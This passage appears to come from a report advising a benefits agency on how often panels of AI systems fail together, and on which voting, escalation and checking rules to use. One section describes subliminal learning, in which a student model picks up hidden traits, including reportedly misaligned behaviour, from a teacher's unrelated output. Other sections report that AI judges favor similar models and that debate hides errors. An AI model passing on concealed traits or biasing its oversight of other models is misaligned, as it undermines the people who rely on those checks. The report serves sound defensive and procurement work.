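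Mixing models helped more than mixing programming languages or prompts. Panels of three programs from the same model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for panels that mixed models. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. The choice of models also mattered. The pair whose failures overlapped least reached 0.59, while five-program panels from one pair of weak models did worse than their members alone. Panels from the most reliable pair were correct 97% of the time, but the stronger model in that pair was correct 98% of the time by itself.

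These results may not carry over to the best current systems. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, and they excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. The stronger models they did test had more distinctive failures. But failures that look different can have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, though most of the programs contained the same reasoning error. Both 2026 studies also examined programs that AI models wrote, not models that judge cases directly. Researchers measure agreement between models that judge cases in other ways.

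It is hard to say in general whether a buyer should spend money on several ordinary systems or one excellent one. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 for several, because voting helps more as the individual programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this in the 1986 data. In NASA's data, however, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on operating conditions, and it tended to help less where the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern will hold. A buyer should therefore test the proposed panel and each of its members on the same cases, which no supplier has seen, and pay for the panel only if it beats the best member or if protection against tampering and outages justifies the cost.

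### Traits that pass from one model to another

AI systems can also come to share flaws in a way that human programmers could not. Developers often train one model on the output of another, a practice known as *distillation*. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even if the output never mentions that trait, which they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell a "teacher" model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues observed this in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, among other models.

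Checking the training text does not prevent a teacher model from passing a bias to its students. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model that was instructed to love a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and it rose even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal.

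The effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen models it tested, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found substantially weaker transfer between different models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that the effect can still occur without a common base model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, this happened in 14% of cases, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

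The training method matters too. Some developers train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They also found it when they retrained all of a student's parameters, so the effect does not depend on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

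Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences for animals, and none tested a bias in decisions about people. But Gisler and colleagues note that earlier work had transmitted misaligned behaviour in the same way. A buyer has good reason to worry if two products use the same base model and one learned from the other, or if both learned from a third. If the base models differ, the evidence that the products would share a hidden trait is weaker, especially when the student model learned only from text.

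### What to ask suppliers

A buyer can use six questions to compare the proposed members of a panel:

| Subject | What to find out | How much a difference is likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who built each system, and whose components it contains | Little by itself |
| Base model | Which model and version each product runs on | More than anything else that researchers varied in the 2026 code experiments, but still far short of independence |
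| Training data | Which past decisions each system learned from, and who made them | Potentially a lot, unless all the records contain the same mistakes |
| Distillation | Whether any system learned from another's text or probabilities, or several from the same teacher | Probably most when the systems also share a base model |
| Instructions | Which prompts, examples and sources of evidence each system uses | Little for new wording, possibly much more for different evidence |
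| Specification | Who wrote the rules, and which of them every system follows | None, if every system still applies the same wrong rule |

Suppliers' answers can rule out panels that differ only in name, such as three products built on one base model. They cannot show that the remaining candidates fail on different cases, because shared components were a poor guide to whether systems failed together in the image tests by Bommasani and colleagues. The answers can also go out of date, so the contract should require suppliers to give notice before they change the base model or train on another system's output.

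The specification needs separate work because every member of the panel depends on it. Before buying, the agency can run the candidate systems on the same claims and investigate each disagreement. Bishop reports that this kind of comparison found 31 of 33 faults in one experiment. It found only 18 of 27 in the 1986 missile programs, where the researchers counted a fault as found only if the majority was right, so the agency should not assume that the outvoted system is the faulty one. Systems that all misread a rule in the same way will not disagree, so the agency also needs some test claims on which every system agrees, with answers that a benefits lawyer has worked out from the law itself.

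A panel cannot correct a wrong rule that all its members follow, so Bishop suggests putting the diversity at a higher level, as in nuclear plants, which protect a reactor with both shutdown rods and borated water. For a benefits agency, this could mean a second check that uses different evidence to answer a different question. For example, before the agency accuses anyone of fraud, a separate system could compare the benefits paid with the claimant's actual weekly pay slips to see whether the agency had overpaid. In Michigan, such a check could have contradicted accusations based on averaged income.

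## Measuring how often the systems fail together

To find out whether the candidate systems fail on different cases, the agency needs a random sample of past claims with known right answers. It runs every system on all of them, using the version, prompt and documents it would use in service. It records each answer rather than only the accuracy totals, because two systems that each get 50 claims wrong may fail on the same 50 or on 100 different ones.

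### Three measures from one table

Suppose that the agency tests systems A and B on 1,000 claims and gets these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| A wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The *joint error rate* is the share of claims that both systems get wrong, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If their failures were independent, it would be 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or 2.5 in 1,000. The joint error rate most directly measures the danger to claimants, but it depends heavily on how accurate the systems are, so it is a poor way to compare pairs of systems.

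The *phi coefficient* allows for accuracy. It is the ordinary correlation between two lists of errors in which 1 stands for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

φ = (p_AB − p_A · p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two error rates and p_AB is the joint error rate. For systems A and B, phi is 0.0175 / 0.0475, or 0.37. Phi is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems fail on exactly the same claims. It can be misleadingly low if one system is much more accurate than the other. For example, if A is wrong on 10% of claims and B on 2%, and A fails on every claim that B gets wrong, then A never catches a mistake by B, but phi is only 0.43.

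*Agreement when both are wrong* is the share of joint failures in which the systems give the same wrong answer. If the agency can pay a claim in full, pay part of it, refuse it or ask for more documents, each claim has three possible wrong answers. Two systems that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. If A and B give the same wrong answer on 14 of their 20 joint failures, the figure is 70%. Those 14 claims are the most dangerous because the matching answers look like confirmation, whereas a disagreement would alert the agency to a problem. The measure is useless when there are only two possible decisions, since two wrong systems must then agree.

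All three measures depend on a small number of joint failures. A count of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 12 to 31 per 1,000 claims, which would put phi between roughly 0.2 and 0.6.

### The effective number of systems

For a larger panel, the agency can calculate phi for every pair and take the average. It can then estimate how many independent systems the panel is worth:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

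Here k is the number of systems. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If k errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n, and setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. Averaging three systems with the φ in the table reduces variance about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

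*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their average φ was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Going from five models to nine added only 0.22 to the effective number, and more models of the same kind would hardly help, because it can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

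The joint failures give a rough check on that figure. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If the models failed independently, this would happen on about one item in 25,000. Two independent models with the same average error rate would both be wrong on about 10.5% of items, and three would all be wrong on about 3.4%, so the nine models failed together less often than two independent models would and more often than three would.

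All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 of them. A rule that escalates disagreements would have missed the other 29, where they all gave the same wrong answer. Reading the joint failures can also reveal a type of error the models share. When all nine were wrong, about half of their mistakes were labeling something a contradiction when most annotators did not.

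Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items, but the benefits agency should not copy that sample size, because Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time. Systems that are wrong on 5% of claims would need about 1,300 claims to produce as many errors.

### What similar systems have in common

The largest set of measurements comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all.

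On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by picking at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who checked only that the models came from different suppliers could have put both on the same panel.

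Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predicted agreement on errors. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher on Hugging Face and 2.2 points higher on Helm when two models had the same developer. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more. After the researchers allowed for these features, agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

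Kim and colleagues do not establish why more accurate models make more similar errors. Accurate models may miss only the questions with a tempting wrong answer, and so choose the same one. A faulty answer key would also produce this pattern, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. A benefits lawyer should check the key before the agency counts a unanimous "error" against its systems.

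The similarity affected applicants in a hiring simulation where each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms made the best hires when they used the latest model from each developer. Those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

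*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between accuracy and similarity among 130 models, even when it compared only models from different developers. Its similarity measure builds on an older one, error consistency. In the agency's table, A and B are both right or both wrong on 94% of claims, compared with the 90.5% expected by chance from their accuracy. The difference is 3.5 of the 9.5 points between chance and complete agreement, so their error consistency is 0.37. This equals phi because A and B have the same error rate.

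Goel and colleagues made two changes. Their measure, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. A model that puts the chance of "refuse" at 51% and one that puts it at 49% would give opposite answers, though they see the claim almost identically. CAPA is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

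Observed agreement is how often the two models would match if each picked its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would match if they gave the right answers the same average probability as these two do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. CAPA suits an agency whose suppliers disclose these probabilities, but it also works without them.

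The researchers used CAPA to study AI judges, which are models that mark other models' answers. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. An agency that used one AI system to write the answer key for the others would therefore miss many of the failures it was looking for.

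### What a buyer can change

As in the code experiments, mixing models helps more than running several copies of one. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on questions about common misconceptions. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula, three copies are equivalent to 1.3 independent systems, and three different models are equivalent to 1.7. In another test, 40 copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.5.

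Begin and colleagues traced part of the problem to preference training, in which developers train a model to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models rated highly. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Most products an agency could buy have had some training of this kind.

Choosing models from different companies reduces shared failures only slightly. In Kohli's panel, phi averaged 0.39 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same one. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items.

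Rewording the instructions barely changed Kohli's results, and asking the models to reason step by step raised phi to 0.46. Begin and colleagues lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving copies of one model distinct roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. That is still no lower than the average for pairs of models from the same company on Kohli's panel, though the two studies used different questions. An agency can try such changes cheaply, but it should measure phi again after each one.

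### Figures that look comparable but are not

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of events in 568 forecasting questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while Spiro's estimate is about 1.3. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three got right with near certainty. The correlation was 0.78.

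This figure is not equivalent to a phi of 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose half the events happen and two people forecast each one by picking a random number between 40% and 60%. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, although their guesses are unrelated. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

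The résumé ratings that Kim and colleagues collected have a similar weakness. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between the errors was about 0.65. But the researchers calculated each error by subtracting their own rating from the model's, using 450 pairs they had rated by hand. Any quirk in a human rating therefore appears in the errors of both models.

How often systems fail together also depends on whether they can decline to answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. When the models had to choose, the three strongest agreed on their errors more than 75% of the time. When models could abstain, agreement fell below a third, the level the researchers treat as random.

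We can't conclude that abstaining made the errors independent. Castleman and colleagues say they measured how often two models agree when both are wrong, but a forced choice between two candidates has only one wrong answer, so that figure would always be 100%. Their random baselines of a half and a third better fit a different measure, how often one model repeats another's error. Accurate models with independent errors would score far below either baseline on that measure.

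When models were allowed to abstain, 93% of the typical model's errors were failures to choose, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. At the benefits agency, an abstention would send the claim to a human reviewer, which takes time but does not in itself harm the claimant. The agency should therefore count abstentions separately from wrong decisions and calculate the joint error rate for each.

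### How the baseline changes the result

The simplest baseline for independence treats all claims as equally hard. Difficulty varies, as Eckhardt and Lee pointed out, so analysts should expect some joint failures beyond that baseline. The number they should expect depends on how they measure difficulty.

Systems A and B failed together on 20 of 1,000 claims. Suppose that, as before, a fifth of the claims come from second-language writers and that each system gets 15% of those wrong and 2.5% of the rest. Suppose also that the agency has tried ten other systems and that most of them failed on the same 100 claims. A and B are each wrong on 40 of those 100 and on 10 of the other 900. The same test results then support three different conclusions:

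| Baseline | Joint failures expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| All claims are equally hard | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Difficulty depends on the claimant's language | 5 | 15 |
| Difficulty depends on whether most other systems failed | 16.1 | 3.9 |

Jo and colleagues found an effect like this in real data. They applied item response theory to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. This method, from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

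Other researchers have concluded that difficulty explains little of why models fail together. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three bands by how much the human annotators had disagreed, then simulated nine models that failed independently within each band. The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, while the real panel was correct 72% of the time. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the real panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with ten bands instead of three.

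Much of the conflict between Kohli and Jo comes from the source of their difficulty ratings. Kohli's ratings reflect what people find hard. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so a flaw that all the models share would make a question look hard, and allowing for difficulty would then hide the flaw. They demonstrated this by analyzing only OpenAI's models, which made the excess correlation almost disappear. It came back as they added models from other developers, because those models got some of the "hard" questions right.

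They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent, so no statistical test can settle which baseline is correct. They advise analysts to justify their choice of baseline, models and questions on substantive grounds, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigate if the results differ. Their own investigation found that models on Hugging Face clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, which is evidence of real shared behaviour. The models on Helm were too similar for them to tell whether the same was true there.

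The baseline helps the agency choose a remedy more than it helps judge the danger, because both systems are wrong on 20 claims whichever row of the table the agency uses. If most other systems also fail on those claims, replacing B with another product will probably not help, and the agency needs different evidence or a human reviewer for claims of that kind. If the excess remains after accounting for claims that other systems also tend to get wrong, A and B probably share a flaw specific to them, and replacing one is worth trying.

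### When nobody knows the right answers

Benefits claims do not come with correct answers to check against, and disagreements between the systems cannot show how often both are wrong. Suppose each system can only pay or refuse a claim, and A and B disagree on 60 of 1,000 claims. Each may be wrong on 30 claims with no overlap, or each may be wrong on 230 claims, including 200 that both get wrong.

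The most reliable method is to have experts decide a random sample of claims without seeing the systems' answers. The sample should include many claims on which the systems agree. Two experts should decide each claim separately. If they often disagree about what the law requires, the specification needs work before anyone can measure errors against it.

Appeals provide some answers at no extra cost, but they miss many errors because people rarely appeal when the agency has overpaid them, and many who were wrongly refused never appeal. Employers also have incomplete answers because, as Castleman and colleagues note, they never find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

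Some statistical methods estimate each judge's error rate from the pattern of agreement alone. The best known is the Dawid-Skene method, which in its standard form assumes that judges err independently once the right answer is fixed. The agency wants to test that assumption. On Kohli's main dataset, the method got 70.7% of items right, less than the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. Its best result on any dataset closed about a tenth of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

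Researchers can also build test cases whose correct answers are known in advance. Castleman and colleagues started with a résumé that met all of a job's requirements, then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications or a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed only in signs of race or gender. Because AI models wrote the résumés, the researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four that had errors.

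The agency could do the same with a claim its lawyers agree is valid. Raising the claimant's income from just below the legal limit to just above it changes the right decision, while changing only the claimant's name should leave the decision the same. Such cases can expose shared mistakes but cannot show how common those mistakes are in ordinary work. They may also be too easy. When Castleman and colleagues switched from invented résumés to adapted real ones, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

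In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict joint failure without any right answers. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the replies of each pair of models compressed together. A compression program saves space by reusing patterns, so two texts with a similar structure take up less space in one file than in two. If x and y are the texts and C is the compressed size, the distance between them is

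(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

For example, two replies that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes together have a distance of 0.42. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to about 2,200 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the same replies with their characters shuffled, which left differences in how the models order and structure their text.

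After the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The effect was small. The average correlation was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used better measures of meaning. Even so, five-model panels chosen for diversity, as measured by remaining distance, gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar accuracy.

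The method needs only ordinary replies from each model, so an agency could use it to decide which combinations to test first. It ranks pairs of models but does not estimate how often both are wrong. The study used benchmark questions with fixed answers, some in mathematics and science. The agency would still need to test its own systems on claims with known answers to measure how often they fail together.

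## Choosing the rule that turns several answers into one decision

Once an agency has measured how often its systems fail together, it can work out what decisions different rules would produce from their answers. It can take a majority vote, or require unanimity and send every disagreement to a person. It can also let one main system decide and have a second check it, or keep a second on standby in case the first stops working.

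The calculations below assume that the benefits agency can only pay or refuse a claim, and that every system gets 5% of the 100,000 claims wrong.

### Majority vote

If each system has an error rate of p and the systems fail independently, a majority of three is wrong when exactly two err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

At 5%, this is the same 0.725% as for the employers' shared panel, so the agency's wrong decisions fall from 5,000 to 725.

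Suppose that the errors of any two systems have a correlation of 0.4, close to the average on Kohli's panel. A beta-binomial model can represent this. Like Eckhardt and Lee's model, it gives each claim its own difficulty, θ, and assumes that the systems err independently on claims of equal difficulty. It also assumes that θ follows a beta distribution across claims, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With an average θ of 5% and a correlation of 0.4, most claims are easy for nearly every system and a few mislead most of them.

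The chance that two given systems are both wrong is p² + 0.4 × p(1 − p), or 2.15%. Under the beta distribution, the chance that all three are wrong is 1.27%. Adding up the three pairs counts each triple failure three times instead of once, so the majority's error rate is 3 × 2.15% − 2 × 1.27%, or 3.9%. That is about 3,900 wrong decisions, so the panel now prevents about 1,100 mistakes instead of 4,275.

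The figure of 3,900 wrong decisions depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the correlation. Other patterns of difficulty with the same correlation would give between about 2,300 and 4,600. The agency should therefore use its own tests to count how often two or more of its three systems are wrong on the same case, rather than rely on the average correlation alone.

### Sending disagreements to people

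If the agency requires unanimity, independent systems disagree on 14,250 claims (3p(1 − p), or 14.25%), and all three are wrong on 12 or 13. At a correlation of 0.4, they disagree on 8,550 claims and are all wrong on about 1,275. Correlation therefore reduces escalations but produces about a hundred times as many mistakes that no disagreement reveals, so a manager who saw only the number of escalations might mistake the drop for an improvement.

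Reviewers make mistakes too, and escalated claims are likely to be harder than average. If they get 10% of those claims wrong, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Sent to people, independent | Wrong decisions, independent | Sent to people, correlation 0.4 | Wrong decisions, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Majority of three | 0 | 725 | 0 | 3,901 |
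| Three must agree, or a person decides | 14,250 | 1,438 | 8,550 | 2,130 |
| Two must agree, or a person decides | 9,500 | 1,200 | 5,700 | 2,720 |

When the systems are independent, reviewers make the decisions worse, because the majority is wrong on only 5% of split votes and the reviewers are wrong more often than that. When the systems are correlated, the majority is wrong on 31% of split votes, so even a mediocre reviewer helps. Two systems backed by a person also make fewer mistakes than three correlated systems that decide by majority vote.

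If each review takes half an hour, 8,550 reviews take 4,275 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs. Compared with the majority vote, the reviews prevent about 1,770 wrong decisions, which works out to nearly five reviews per wrong decision prevented. The benefit disappears if reviewers see the vote and side with the majority, because the agency then pays for the reviews and still makes 3,901 mistakes. Reviewers should therefore record a decision before they see how the systems voted.

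They should also review some claims on which the systems agree. In a random sample of 1,000 unanimous decisions, about 14 would be wrong at a correlation of 0.4, and probably none if the systems were independent. The agency would miss most of the 1,275 mistakes this way, but it would learn that they exist.

Requiring unanimity from a larger panel catches more mistakes but creates more work. With five systems at the same correlation, unanimous errors fall to about 650 and escalations rise to about 11,900. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. They calculate that the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet 61% of votes have at least two advisers on each side. A large panel therefore needs a lower threshold than unanimity, and its reviewers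 need to know that split votes are normal.

### A checker or a standby

The last row of the table describes a main system with a checker that does the same job. Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement, in which either of two programs can shut down the reactor. Bishop calculates that if three quarters of the available programs have no faults, a randomly chosen pair is safe 94% of the time, while a majority vote among three is guaranteed to mask any faults only 84% of the time. The pair does better because shutting down is always safe. A benefits agency has no equivalent safe action, since a claimant whose payment stops during an investigation may be unable to pay the rent.

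A checker is more useful if it relies on different evidence from the models it checks. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge whether 3,241 computer programs were correct. When the models split four to three, a checker ran part of the program's test suite, and its result replaced one of the majority's votes. Replacing one vote cannot overturn a wider majority, so Shu ran the checker on only 16.2% of the programs. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

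But the checker alone was right 87.6% of the time. The panel made 370 of its 569 mistakes by wider majorities, where the checker had no influence. The study's design favored the checker, which ran part of the test suite used to determine the right answers and so never rejected a correct program. Still, an agency with a check this good should consider running it on every claim and letting it overrule the panel.

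A standby leaves all 5,000 ordinary mistakes in place, because it acts only when the main system stops. Whatever stops the main system may also stop the standby. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp recount the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software. A number too large for the software to handle shut down the backup unit and then the active one.

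### Why more votes do not bring certainty

The case for large panels rests on the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions: every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the voters are right or wrong independently. If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as an odd-sized group grows. For the benefits agency, going from three independent systems to five would cut wrong decisions from 725 to 116.

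At a correlation of 0.4, the same change cuts errors only from 3,901 to about 3,550. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) derives the limit for very large groups. The voters in its model copy one another, but their votes follow the same beta-binomial distribution as those of the agency's systems. As the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right. With the agency's figures, that share is 2.9%, so even an unlimited number of systems would get about 2,900 claims wrong, because adding votes on those claims makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

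The 1986 missile programs showed that keeping voters apart does not make them independent. According to the encyclopedia, analysts can restore independence by considering only cases that share the same common causes of error, such as misleading evidence. But in some of these groups of cases, the shared causes will mislead most voters, and the theorem's other assumption will fail.

Braha and de Aguiar also prove that a very large group does better than any one of its members, but only if all the members are equally accurate. In practice their accuracy differs, and a panel can do worse than its best member. Suppose that one system is wrong on 2% of 100,000 claims and two others are wrong on 8% each. If those two are wrong together on 3% of the claims, a correlation of about 0.32, the majority is wrong on that 3% whatever the best system answers. The panel then makes at least 3,000 mistakes,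 compared with 2,000 by the best system alone.

Kohli found that a nine-model panel was less accurate than its best member on two of three language datasets. The panel was right 77.7% of the time on one, against 84.2% for its best member, and 88.7% against 91.2% on another. On the third, the panel was ahead by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. But correlated errors do not always make a panel worse than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts that labeled product data were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent voters, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. An agency cannot tell from the effective number of voters whether its panel will outperform its best member, because that number does not reflect how much better the best member is than the rest.

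### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

A majority vote treats the two kinds of mistake alike. Suppose that 80,000 of the agency's claims are valid and 20,000 are not, and that the error rate and correlation are the same in both groups:

| Rule | Valid claims refused | Invalid claims paid |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 3,121 | 780 |
| Refuse only if all three refuse | 1,020 | 1,965 |
| Pay only if all three would pay | 7,860 | 255 |

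The second rule prevents about 2,100 wrong refusals but adds about 1,185 wrong payments. It is better if a wrong refusal does at least 56% as much harm as a wrong payment. For most benefits, a wrong refusal does more harm than that, since the agency can try to recover an overpayment but cannot undo an eviction caused by a refusal. The same reasoning supports requiring unanimity before accusing someone of fraud, just as Volokh's jury of programs would have to be unanimous to convict.

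Other decisions call for the third rule, which approves only when every system approves. *Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) gives the example of a doctoral thesis, which passes only if every examiner agrees. The rule would also suit a license to operate dangerous machinery. But requiring unanimity, whether to approve or to refuse, gives each system a veto, and that can help an attacker. If the agency refuses a claim only when all three systems refuse it, anyone who controls one system can get any claim paid.

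### When there are more than two possible answers

Voting requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. For amounts of money, Boiten suggests taking the median or the average. If three systems calculate a monthly payment of $410, $412 and $900, the median is $412, while the average is $574, which none of them proposed. If the answers are categories and all three differ, Boiten prefers raising an error flag to choosing one, since at least two must be wrong. At the agency, the flag would send the claim to a reviewer.

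Written decisions are harder to compare because two correct decision letters can be worded differently. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose reducing each output to a small set of possible decisions and voting on those. The agency could have every system fill in the same form, with fields for eligibility, amount, start date and the legal rule it applied. They also propose having one system draft a decision and the rest approve or reject it. This is simpler, but the other systems judge only whether the draft looks acceptable instead of deciding the case themselves, so they may approve a plausible mistake.

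Voting on reasons can also give a different result from voting on outcomes. Suppose that a claimant must live in the state and have a low income. One system finds that she lives elsewhere, another finds that she earns too much, and the third finds that she meets both conditions. Two of the three would refuse the claim, but for each condition, two of the three find that she meets it. If the agency refused the claim, it would have to rely on a reason that most of its systems reject. It should decide in advance whether the vote is on conditions or outcomes, and send a claim to a person when the two results conflict.

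Voting in stages can cause a similar reversal. In Boiten's example, nine programs are split into three groups. Five answer 1 and four answer 2. All three programs in one group answer 1, but each of the other two groups favors 2 by two to one, so the final answer is 2. An agency that buys three products, each with its own internal panel, may have this problem without noticing.

### Letting the systems discuss a case

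Researchers have tried having language models discuss the evidence before they vote, as a human jury does. In this method, called *multi-agent debate*, each model answers, reads the others' answers and arguments, and may then change its answer.

When models debate and then vote, most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reaches this conclusion, and in its tests a majority vote among copies of a small Qwen model raised average accuracy from 72% to 77%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a control condition in which three copies of a model reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing one another's. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two models, and the result for a third was inconclusive. But debate also produced more unanimous wrong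 answers than the control condition, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

Batra and colleagues also ran longer debates. After 12 rounds, three debating copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while three copies that reconsidered alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. In the shorter debates, when copies that had split two to one became unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer on 73% to 83% of questions. The models were small, and the three debaters in each debate were copies of the same model, the arrangement least likely to produce a useful argument.

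*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) tested a more varied panel, with seven models from seven companies judging whether programs were correct. One round of debate raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on two thirds of the panel's errors. After three rounds, every wrong decision was unanimous, so a rule that escalates disagreements would have caught none of them.

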